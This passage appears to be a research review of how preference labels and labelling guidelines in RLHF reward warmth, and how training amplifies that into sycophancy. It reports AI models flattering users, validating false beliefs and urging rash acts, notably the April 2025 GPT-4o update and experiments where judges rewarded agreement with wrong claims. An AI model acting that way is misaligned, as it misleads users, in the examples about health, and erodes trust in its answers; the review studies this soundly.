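Some differences may come from the raters themselves. In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) studied how people's demographics and empathy relate to their preferences among chatbot responses to personal dilemmas. They also analysed the language of the responses, including emotional tone and agency (how far the wording presents people as able to act).

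Researchers found significant divides between demographic groups and identified wording that predicts the differences, such as power verbs and tentative phrasing. If an answer to a dilemma opens with "you might want to consider", it could therefore appeal to one group and irritate another, even if both agreed with the advice.

This result and Prolific's finding that demographics explain only about 1% of the variation in how people judge chatbots can both be right, because a difference can be statistically significant and still account for little of the variation between individuals. Prolific also studied how people weigh a conversation as a whole, whereas dilemmas involve moral and practical judgements on which people's values differ. Raters in HUMAINE tended to repeat their own patterns of judgement, so individuals can differ consistently even when age and country are poor predictors of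 which pattern a person will show.

A correlation with rater empathy would need careful interpretation. Empathetic people might like emotional wording because they value it, or dislike it because they notice when it is formulaic. They might also pay more attention to how the advice would affect the other people in the dilemma, which is a matter of content rather than tone. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need counterfactual pairs and an empathy score for each rater.

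A reward model usually gives each response a single score for everybody. If two groups of raters have opposite tastes, the group that contributes more labels will have more influence on that score. Hiring more experts would change the balance between groups, but it wouldn't remove the disagreement.

### Could a rater's own distress change the labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long periods of stressful work could change a rater's preferences. Someone who has spent weeks reading disturbing material might come to favour responses that offer immediate, intense validation, even to a user who mainly needs advice. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured any such effect.

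Workers who compare chatbot responses might experience psychological strain in two ways. They might move between labelling harmful content and comparing responses, and carry strain from one task to the other. Or the comparison work might itself expose them to distressing conversations. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is much less about people who compare supportive replies.

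The proposal differs from sycophancy because the response need not agree with anything the user believes. It also differs from ordinary disagreement, since the same rater would choose differently under different conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express this by letting the scores in the Bradley-Terry model depend on the rater's state, $s$, and then averaging over the states in which people made the labels:

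$$\bar{P}(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sigma(r_{A,s} - r_{B,s})\right]$$

Here $r_{A,s}$ is the score that response A would have for a rater in state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over states. The reward model learns from this average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose the warmer of two equally good responses 55% of the time in their usual state and 70% of the time when distressed. If a fifth of the labels come from distressed raters, the warmer response will win 58% of the time. The reward model would score it about 0.32 points higher, compared with 0.20 if all the raters were in their usual state. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 0.32 more precise.

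If strain pushed different raters in different directions, these changes would largely cancel out. They wouldn't cancel if most distressed raters moved towards warmth. Shared working conditions could cause a further problem by making raters' errors resemble one another. With $n$ raters whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent opinions is in effect

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

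so 100 raters with a correlation of just 0.05 would provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal this, because people under the same strain might agree very well.

The hypothesis will be hard to test with existing data. Preference datasets often record when each label was made, but they don't reliably identify the rater, and they seldom record workload, breaks or what the rater had read beforehand. The plan includes auditing publicly available models for signs of the proposed style, such as very early and strong validation. The audit could show how common the style is, but not that distressed raters caused it, since ordinary raters who like warmth could teach a model the same style.

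A more convincing test would follow individual raters. A company could show them the same pairs of responses at random points in a working week, each pair giving identical advice in a warm and a plain version, and randomly assign some raters to difficult material beforehand. If those raters then chose the warm version more often, and returned to their earlier choices after a rest, their state of mind would be the most likely explanation. The experiment would need ethical safeguards because it would deliberately distress people. Companies that already rotate workers between tasks could learn something from their existing records without exposing anyone to more distressing material.

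## What do labelling guidelines say about tone, and do they work?

Some published guidelines tell raters to reward a friendly tone. Others put accuracy first, which helps only when raters can tell which answer is accurate. No published experiment seems to have varied only what raters were told about tone, so it is unclear how much these instructions change the labels. Related experiments suggest that raters respond more to a specific question about the text than to a general principle.

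### What developers asked raters to do

OpenAI's labelling instructions for InstructGPT are probably the best known. They define a good output as helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks they rank truth and harmlessness above helpfulness. A labeller could prefer the less truthful output if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, but not in high-stakes areas such as medical advice or therapy. The instructions list kindness under harmlessness, along with avoiding abusive language and bad real-world advice. A labeller could therefore mark a cold answer down as harmful, although OpenAI was probably thinking of insults rather than answers lacking sympathy.

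However, contractors used this order only to evaluate the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues had them put helpfulness above both truthfulness and harmlessness when making the labels that trained the reward model. We can therefore infer little from the accuracy-first rule about what InstructGPT learned from its labels.

Anthropic's instructions for HH-RLHF mention tone more directly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces parts of them, including a statement that the AI should always be polite and friendly. Crowdworkers also read that helping someone in a difficult personal situation might involve empathy, whereas someone with a practical request just wants a concise response. In one worked example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the model calls the pets cute and asks for a fuller description. Anthropic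 calls this response friendly but criticizes it for being indirect.

The same instructions tell workers to fact-check specific claims, distrust statistics and web links, and be very careful not to reward the AI for saying something false. On important or sensitive questions, responses should show extra humility and suggest seeking expert advice. The published extracts contain no warning about flattery. The closest is a later message to selected workers, which says the model should contradict a user who asks why machine screws belong in a pan of pasta.

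*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lists 23 short rules for Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that could search the web and show its evidence. Several limit how personal Sparrow can be by barring it from building a relationship with the user or claiming to have feelings. Another requires it to suggest a doctor instead of offering medical advice. No rule requires warmth, though the text that set up the model described it as respectful and polite.

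These rules influenced Sparrow's preference labels less than one might expect. Raters applied them in a separate task, where they tried to make Sparrow break a rule. Many of the people who chose between responses had never done that task, and the researchers suspect that some unknowingly picked responses that broke the rules. A rater who had never seen the rule about relationships would not have known to mark down a response for sounding like a devoted friend.

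*Llama 2* (2023) describes what Meta asked of the people who wrote example responses for its model to imitate. The responses had to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and harmlessness came first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. Meta did not list warmth as a requirement. These instructions matter for preference labels because a model trained on the examples then produces the responses that raters compare. If the writers are all fairly formal, raters may never see a gushing answer.

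Nvidia's first two HelpSteer datasets (2023 and 2024) score responses separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They have no score for warmth, so a rater who liked a response for its kindness could express that only through one of these five scores, most likely helpfulness.

Two studies left more to the rater's judgment. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive. The researchers took care not to suggest that a more personalised answer was better. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of the informal tests people use to compare chatbots, six annotators judged responses to coding requests on behalf of a described user. The researchers gave them a separate scale for tone and style and told them that correctness was not the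 criterion.

The instructions compare as follows:

| Labels | Does tone count? | Does accuracy come first? | Do raters check facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Kindness counts, under harmlessness | Yes, with harmlessness, for most tasks | No instruction to look things up in the published extract |
| HH-RLHF | Yes, politeness, friendliness and sometimes empathy | No fixed order, but falsehoods earn no reward | Yes, for specific claims |
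| Sparrow, preference task | Left to the rater | No fixed order, but questions about plausibility come before the choice | Only against evidence on the screen |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Left to the rater | Left to the rater | Left to the rater |
| *From Feelings to Metrics* | Yes, on its own scale | No | No, correctness is not the criterion |

### The mole under three guidelines

The earlier example of the changing mole has three answers: the comforting one, the plain one, and the corrected version, which opens with sympathy and then gives the plain answer's advice.

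Under OpenAI's evaluation instructions, the plain answer is clearly better than the comforting one, because the comforting one is false, medical advice is high-stakes, and telling someone to wait could cause physical harm. The instructions are less help in choosing between the plain and corrected versions, since both are truthful and could prevent harm. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked contractors which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and many people would choose the one with the sympathetic opening.

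The result is less certain when labellers prioritise helpfulness, as they did for the training labels. A contractor who knew about melanoma would find the bad advice unhelpful, but one who didn't might think the comforting answer was helpful because it gave the user the permission to wait that they wanted.

Anthropic's instructions favour the corrected version most clearly, because it is friendly, shows some understanding and sends the user to a doctor. The plain answer should still beat the comforting one, because workers were supposed to check specific claims such as the promise that the mole can safely wait. But if a worker skips that check, the two other instructions, on friendliness and empathy, both favour the comforting answer, because it shows empathy to a worried user and is friendlier than a reply that opens with "No".

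Under the guideline from *From Feelings to Metrics*, a labeller could legitimately prefer the comforting answer if the described user were an anxious person who likes gentle replies and correctness didn't count. The researchers wrote the instruction for a study of coding style, where it makes sense, and nobody has proposed it for medical questions. But the resulting labels would look like any others, so a developer who trained on them without reading the instructions could easily assume they measured the quality of an answer rather than how well it suited the described user.

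Sparrow's questions also allow raters to approve the comforting answer. Before choosing, raters judged whether each response was plausible, meaning reasonable, on topic and possibly true. Many changed moles are harmless, so "this is nothing to be afraid of" could be true. If Sparrow had also displayed a web page that said moles often change with age, a rater might have called the answer supported. The researchers acknowledge that a supported statement is not necessarily correct.

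### Putting accuracy first

If guidelines rank accuracy above tone, tone should decide only between responses that are equally accurate. In practice, it decides between responses that look equally accurate to the rater. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one response is more accurate in 40% of pairs and raters notice the difference in half of those. They will then see no difference in accuracy in 80% of all pairs, and could choose by tone in every one of these while still following the instruction.

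Raters may also agree with the priority and still reward something else. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM's participants, before they began, rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100 on average, almost as high as helpfulness. When they rated real responses, people who gave a quality higher priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on the text measure of that quality. This suggests that telling raters to value accuracy mostly makes them reward answers that seem accurate, and a confident, caring answer may already seem so. It doesn't prove that people ignored the facts, because some of the text measures were poor, especially the one for factuality.

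In the same study, participants' specific requests predicted their ratings better. People who had asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation. By analogy, a guideline such as "give no credit for compliments on the question" might change labels more than "prioritise truthfulness". But those participants were describing their own preferences, which are easier to act on than someone else's rule.

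### Asking raters to check facts

Anthropic's detailed instructions for HH-RLHF warned workers that the assistant often invents websites, told them to view any link with great suspicion, and included an invented link as an example. Workers still often preferred responses with dead links, although opening a link takes seconds.

Few workers may have read the warning. The basic instructions appeared in a pop-up window, and the detailed ones were on a separate linked page. Anthropic may also have added the warning after it noticed the problem, in which case some of the labels came first. Pay probably mattered too. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who supplied about 80% of the data, earned a fixed amount per task, and the researchers note that this encouraged quicker conversations. A worker who spent five minutes reading about melanoma would have earned less per hour than one who quickly picked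 the nicer answer.

Hourly pay removes that penalty but doesn't guarantee that annotators check much. Annotators for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, earned $16 an hour and averaged about three minutes per comparison. Most people take around 100 seconds to read two 200-word responses, which would leave little more than a minute to compare them and look anything up. That is enough time to look up the date of a battle, but someone who had never heard of melanoma would struggle to judge two answers about a mole.

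DeepMind showed Sparrow's raters the evidence beside the response, in a passage of up to 500 characters from a web page, and the raters said whether it convinced them that the answer was correct. Checking this way takes very little effort, and it should reduce the influence of tone because raters can rely on more than the chatbot's manner. But Sparrow found the passage itself, and a model that had learned to please might also find a passage that reassures the user. Sparrow often found convincing search results for medical answers that broke its rule against giving medical advice.

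Before seeing any response, raters also said whether the AI should search the internet for support. In about 7% of cases, they said evidence was needed and Sparrow then gave none. In about half of those cases, the raters decided after reading the reply that evidence wouldn't have been useful. They may have been right, since some questions turn out to be simpler than they look. But it shows how easily a person's idea of what an answer needs can shift after reading one. A rater who had first written down "must say how soon to see a doctor" would at least have to drop that requirement knowingly before choosing the comforting answer.

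### Written reasons

Some developers ask raters to explain their choices, hoping this will make them think harder. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made these explanations optional. PRISM's participants rated the importance of various reasons after each conversation and left open-ended comments with a median length of 25 words.

Raters can sincerely explain a choice and still be wrong about what caused it. Chen and colleagues write that a person who says they chose a response because it was helpful may be accurately describing how it seemed to them, without knowing which words made it seem that way. In their data, the reasons people gave followed their impressions of the response more closely than its measurable features. So a rater swayed by a kind tone could honestly write "more trustworthy", and a researcher searching the notes for complaints about tone would not find any.

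Asking raters for specifics would probably be more useful. An instruction such as "Quote the sentence that is wrong" is hard to answer from a general impression, and a rater who can't find such a sentence in either response learns that they haven't compared accuracy. This approach is untested for tone, and it would slow the work down.

### Tests for raters, and what agreement can show

OpenAI, DeepMind and *HREF* all screened their raters. OpenAI compared candidates' rankings of model outputs with those of its researchers, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. It also tested whether candidates could spot sensitive content and respond to it well. For *HREF*, 50 people took a qualification task and 16 joined the final group. DeepMind gave raters five to ten practice tasks, showed them the right answer and the reasoning after each, and kept data only from people who passed at least 75% of its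 comprehension checks.

Screening tests exclude raters who click at random or misread the task. They reduce the influence of tone only if some test questions pair a pleasant but incorrect answer with a plain but correct one. If the researchers who choose the correct answers like a warm style, the tests will select raters who share that preference.

After the screening, agreement is still modest:

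| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF crowdworkers with Anthropic's researchers | about 63% |
| Sparrow's raters on the best of three responses | 67% |
| *HREF* annotators with one another, by type of task | about 60% to 74% |
| Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* with their own earlier choices | 68% |

These figures are not directly comparable because guessing produces about 50% agreement with two options and about 33% with three. Relative to chance, Sparrow's 67% is further ahead of Anthropic's 63% than the raw figures suggest.

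The last row comes from ten people who came back after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Taken at face value, it implies a good deal of noise. Suppose each person has a settled preference for every pair and each choice matches it with probability $p$. Two choices agree if both match or both miss, so

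$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$$

which gives $p = 0.8$. One choice in five would go against the person's own settled preference. Two raters with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time, so Anthropic's 63% need not mean that its workers and researchers wanted very different things. Noise of this size also hides effects of tone. If people's settled preference was for the warmer response in 60% of pairs, their labels would favour it in only 56%.

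*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with the noise by testing models only on pairs where the participant rated one response much better, because those choices were more consistent. That makes sense for measuring a model, but it excludes the close comparisons, where tone probably matters most.

Using agreement to grade individual raters can backfire. When Anthropic had workers review each other's conversations, those who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to choose between. Dropping the low scorers would have removed many of these workers. Raters who are all too easily swayed by reassurance would also get high agreement scores, and raters under the same strain might too.

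### Do instructions change what people do?

The closest thing to a test with human raters is an experiment on Sparrow, but it concerns harm rather than tone. DeepMind collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. In about half of them, participants tried to make it break one particular rule, such as the ban on financial advice. In the others, they tried to make it say anything harmful, and their instructions listed all the specific harm rules as examples.

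People who had one rule to think about were more likely to get the chatbot to break it than people who had a list of rules. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people with the list seldom thought of even though it was included. People can evidently fail to think of a problem even when a long guideline mentions it, so raters may well overlook a warning about flattery on the fourth page of a document.

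Two other raters then judged every conversation against each rule. DeepMind measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.37 for the question of whether the chatbot had said anything harmful. It was 0.53 when the researchers combined the answers about specific harms into a single verdict on the same conversations. The 95% intervals (0.29 to 0.46 and 0.47 to 0.59) don't overlap, so wording almost certainly made some difference. Part of the gain may come from the combining, because several judgments together can be steadier than one. Raters may also agree more on a narrow question without being more accurate.

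For tone, the equivalent would be to replace "which response is better?" with questions such as "does either response promise something it can't know?" The Sparrow result gives some reason to expect raters to answer such questions more consistently, but it doesn't show whether their answers would change which response they preferred.

LLM judges allow cleaner tests because they are easier to instruct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. For each value, they wrote one scoring instruction that emphasised it and one that suppressed it, then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often under the emphasising instructions than under the suppressing ones. Among values picked at random, some increased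 inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Instructing a judge to reward empathy can therefore make a model agree with mistakes more often, but the effect was modest even for values chosen because they looked risky.

*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) reports a larger change. Rewriting the guidelines for a text-labelling task raised a model's agreement with the reference labels from 0.36 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect. Some improvement was expected, because the researchers revised the guidelines to bring the model closer to those labels. Preference labels have no agreed reference, so their guidelines can't be revised in the same way. A model also processes the whole guideline for every item it labels, which no crowdworker does.

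### The experiment that is missing

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows what a proper test would look like, although it studies rating scales. For each task, people rated the same kind of material with the same interface and procedure. Only the range of the scale varied (0–5, 0–10 or 0–100), so any difference in the ratings should come from the scale.

To test whether instructions about tone work, researchers could give the same pairs of responses to two randomly chosen groups of raters. The groups would get the same instructions, except that one group would also get a paragraph about ignoring praise and reassurance. The pairs should include warm and plain versions of both correct and incorrect answers. Suppose raters with the ordinary instructions choose the warmer of two equally correct responses 55% of the time, and the extra paragraph reduces that to 50%. Detecting the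 change reliably would take about 1,600 labels from each group, or more if a few people supplied most of them. Some companies collect hundreds of thousands of labels, so they may well have run this experiment without publishing the result.

Raters in Community Alignment barely preferred the more agreeable response, whereas those in HH-RLHF and on Arena modestly preferred it. The way Community Alignment collected its labels might explain the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly recommend representative groups of annotators and more varied sampling to reduce the reward for unwarranted agreement.

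That could be right, but the datasets differ in more than their instructions. They also differ in their raters, their prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and the subject and accuracy of the users' claims. If all the responses to a prompt treat a claim in the same way, raters cannot show a preference for agreement, however badly the guideline is written.

Even a comparison within one company can mislead. OpenAI reversed the order of priorities in its labelling guidelines between training and final evaluation, but the contractors were also judging different models by then. A shift in their labels towards truthful answers could therefore have come from changes in the answers rather than in the guidelines.

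### When one impression spreads across every scale

Separate scales for correctness and style are meant to let raters reward a kind answer without raising its accuracy score. If kindness raises the accuracy score anyway, the separation has partly failed. Two findings suggest that judgments of one quality can affect scores for another. A single factor explains most of the variation in HUMAINE's ratings, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters also gave irrelevant responses lower marks for factual accuracy.

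Whether this defeats the purpose depends on how large the halo is. Suppose, with invented scores out of 5, that a rater gives the plain answer about the mole 4 for correctness and 2 for style. Without any halo, the comforting answer would get 3 and 5. A developer who weights correctness at 80% and style at 20% then gets these totals:

| Halo on the comforting answer's correctness | Plain answer | Comforting answer |
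|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Half a point | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| One point | 3.6 | 4.2 |

A halo of half a point is enough to make the wrong answer win. The developer can fix that by raising the weight on correctness to 90%, which gives the plain answer 3.8 and the comforting one 3.65. This doesn't work for a halo of one point, because the two answers then have the same correctness score and any weight on style makes the comforting answer win. Separate scales therefore still help as long as the halo is smaller than the difference in accuracy that the rater can see. That difference would be large for a dermatologist, but may be close to zero for someone who knows nothing about moles.

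Guidelines can tell raters to score each quality separately. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, instructed its LLM judges to treat ten qualities as independent and to describe what each reply did, not whether it was the right thing to say. That should reduce the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of a reply raises all its scores. Human raters may find such instructions harder to follow if, like Nisbett and Wilson's students, they don't notice the effect.

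The order of the questions may slightly reduce the effect of tone. Sparrow's raters judged plausibility and evidence before they picked a favourite, so they had not yet committed to a choice they would want to justify. If Hosking and colleagues are right about priming, people who have just looked for errors will also weigh them more heavily in the overall choice. But raters read any kind words in the response before they answer the first question, so tone may still affect their answers.

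Dividing the work between two groups of labellers would be safer. One group could check a list of the claims with the sympathy and praise removed, so that they see "it can safely wait until your check-up in spring" without "please be kind to yourself until then". The other group could compare the full responses for tone. Nobody would rate both, so a labeller's opinion of the tone couldn't affect their rating of the claims, or the reverse. This would cost more because two groups have to review each response, and someone would still have to decide how much a kind manner should count. It would also work badly for reassurance, because "this is nothing to be afraid of" is both a claim and a comfort.

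## What do models learn from labels that reward warmth?

A model trained on labels that slightly favour warmth can become much warmer than the labels would suggest, because training keeps moving it towards whatever scores higher. Researchers disagree about whether it also becomes less accurate. Direct evidence is scarce because the main experiments trained models on LLM judges' scores or on rewritten examples instead of human preference labels.

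### How a 60% preference can become a 98% habit

In an earlier example, raters picked the warmer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time, and the reward model fitted those labels best by scoring warm responses about 0.4 points higher. At that stage, the model has not amplified the raters' preference for warmth, because a 0.4-point gap corresponds to the same 60% rate.

The growth comes in the last stage, when the language model learns to write high-scoring responses. In the formula that Ouyang and colleagues maximised, $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training continued until it could gain nothing more, the odds of the model writing a warm response instead of a plain one would be

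$$\frac{P(\text{warm})}{P(\text{plain})} = \frac{P_0(\text{warm})}{P_0(\text{plain})} \times e^{(r_{\text{warm}} - r_{\text{plain}})/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting model's probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $e^{\,r_{\text{warm}} - r_{\text{plain}}}$ is the odds that a rater prefers the warm response, here 1.5 to 1. Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. For a model that begins by writing warm responses half the time, these are the results:

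| Raters choose the warm response | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% of the time | 53% | 56% | 65% | 77% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |

With a $\beta$ of 1, the model is warm exactly as often as raters prefer it to be. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it is warm 98% of the time, although raters chose the plain response in four pairs out of ten. This happens because training optimizes the model to win each comparison rather than to match the raters' mix of choices. If warmth wins even slightly more often than it loses, the best strategy is to be warm every time.

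*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same idealised case for sycophancy, in which the reward model has unlimited data and training reaches the exact optimum. It attributes the problem to the preferences rather than to reward model errors, which fits the table above, where the reward model makes no mistakes. Real training is approximate at both stages, as the paper acknowledges, so the actual growth could be smaller or larger.

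A warmer model does not necessarily make more errors. If raters also reward accuracy, the highest-scoring response is both warm and correct, like the corrected answer about the mole, which opens with sympathy and then says to book an appointment. Warmth and accuracy conflict when the warmth depends on a false claim, such as the reassurance that a changing mole is harmless.

Suppose raters know so little about moles that when two answers have the same tone, they pick the correct one only 55% of the time. When two answers have the same content, they pick the warmer one 60% of the time. They would then prefer the comforting wrong answer to the plain correct one about 55% of the time. If the model started out giving each answer equally often, training with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would make it give the wrong one about 89% of the time. But if raters picked the correct answer 80% of the time when the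 tone was the same, the trained model would almost never give the wrong one. Training amplifies preferences for warmth and accuracy equally, so the outcome depends on which is stronger.

A reward model also has to score responses unlike any that raters compared. If it learned from the labels to add 0.4 points for one warm sentence, it may well add more for a second and a third, even though raters might have found three tiresome. This kind of extrapolation could have produced the effusive Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick, though no public evidence confirms this.

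### Do reward models exaggerate what people prefer?

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four public reward models, all trained on a collection of preference datasets called Skywork, on their pairs of rewritten responses. In each pair, one version has more of one of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. The reward models scored both versions, and on average they disagreed with the majority choice of three people in 39.4% of pairs.

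Four of the features have nothing to do with tone. The second and third columns below show how often each side favoured the version with more of the feature:

| Feature | Reward models | People | Pairs in which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | – |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |

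Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one response used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn small imbalances in the labels into much stronger preferences.

The jargon figures don't fit that description very well. The reward models favoured jargon in 47.5% of the test pairs, slightly less often than the training labels did. But the people in the test behaved differently, perhaps because jargon in an ordinary response often comes with expertise, whereas in the test it was added for no reason. The reward models seem to have learned to favour jargon because it usually accompanied something valuable. Similarly, if the kinder responses in a dataset are also more thorough, a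 reward model may give a higher score for kind words even when the response isn't thorough.

The results for sycophancy were different. Each of the 100 prompts expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the sycophantic version agreed with the user more, validated their perspective and echoed their wording. People chose it about half the time and the reward models favoured it slightly less often, so there is no sign that these reward models exaggerate people's preference for sycophancy.

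Even so, the reward models disagreed with people in 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, but people hardly agreed with one another either. The researchers gave a pair an agreement score of 1 if all three people made the same choice and two-thirds if they split two to one. The sycophancy pairs averaged 0.741, and three people choosing at random would average 0.75. The majority choice in many of these pairs was probably close to random, and no reward model could have predicted it.

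The LLM judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge could therefore add a bias towards agreement that the human raters didn't have. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs for each of the five features, but the models' disagreement with people on sycophancy rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

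### What happens when a judge values support

An LLM judge's preferences depend partly on its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this when they trained copies of a small Llama model on scores from judges told to emphasise or suppress values such as empathy and supportiveness.

Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote the judge's instructions. The researchers didn't mention sycophancy in their request, but some of the instructions defined kindness as agreement. Under those for supportiveness, the judge should penalise responses that challenge the user's position and reward those that "validate their views". Under those for social harmony, it should favour avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A judge following these instructions would mark down the plain answer about the mole for its content as well as its tone.

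The researchers then gave the trained models about 3,300 messages designed to invite agreement. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of responses when the judge used in training emphasised a value, 36.93% when it suppressed the value, and 37.89% when it was neutral. Emphasising a value therefore raised the rate by about two percentage points, and suppressing it lowered the rate by about one.

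The gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. It showed no sign of levelling off, so longer training might have widened it further.

The training method, GRPO, may contribute to this growth. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the judge scores them all. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a response that scores 7.1 when three others score 7 gets almost exactly the same boost as one that scores 10 when three others score 7. When responses are otherwise equally good, a judge's slight preference for the more supportive one can influence training as much as a strong preference would.

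The effect also varied between values, and was largest for supportiveness, with a gap of 5.98 points. Oddly, the model trained to suppress empathy agreed inappropriately slightly more often than the neutral one, though less often than the model trained to emphasise it. Rewarding a lack of empathy evidently didn't make the model better at disagreeing.

The experiment shows that rewarding a kind-sounding value can teach a model to agree with mistakes, at least when the instructions describe the value in those terms. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers looked for risky values and trained only one small model. The model also didn't learn from human labels. A person asked to reward supportive responses might interpret "supportive" as Claude Opus did, or might think a supportive friend would recommend seeing a doctor.

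### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model becoming too eager to please involved real users' feedback. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

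OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from earlier the same week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

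A small change in the balance between reward signals could plausibly have a large effect on how often a model flatters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal takes half a point off a flattering response and the thumbs data adds one point. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. If it has 60%, flattery raises the total by 0.1 points. For a model that starts out flattering half the time, training with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would reduce flattery to 12% of responses in the first case and raise it to 73% in the second.

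OpenAI's account doesn't prove the cause, though. The company calls it an early assessment and publishes no measurements. To show that the thumbs data was responsible, OpenAI would need to train the same model without that signal and compare the two, which it doesn't report doing. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations.

Memory is a credible alternative cause. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later gave 14 models a paragraph about the user immediately before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, including GPT-4o, without further training. The users were synthetic and the messages were written to invite agreement, so the effect in ordinary use could be much smaller.

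A thumbs-up also differs from a preference label because it judges one response on its own, and it comes from the person who asked the question, who may have enjoyed being agreed with. However, when OpenAI tests new models on small groups of users, it normally looks at side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs and usage patterns. Users who tried the update in these tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the user results were positive.

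This is reasonable evidence that short-term user feedback can fail to reveal that a model is sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about warmth, because the faults OpenAI describes include encouraging anger and rash decisions, and a model could do either without being especially warm.

### Do warmer models make more mistakes?

If labels make a model warmer, they may also lead it to make more errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth has this effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses to be warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer responses.

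The experiment tests the effect of making a model warm. It can't show whether preference labels make models warm, because the training used no rater comparisons and no reward model.

The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The increases, averaged over the five models, were:

| Test | Increase in error rate (points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 8.4 |
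| Disinfo (promoting conspiracy theories) | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 |

The overall increase was 7.43 points. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points presumably describes particular models or situations. For example, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and it was 11 points when they stated a wrong belief along with the question. So the warm models did worst in situations roughly like that of a frightened person who hopes a mole can wait.

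Several checks count against simpler explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on knowledge, so the training hadn't damaged them generally. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. The researchers also trained three of the models on direct, concise and unemotional "cold" rewrites of the same conversations. These models ranged from making 3 points more errors than the originals to making 13 points fewer.

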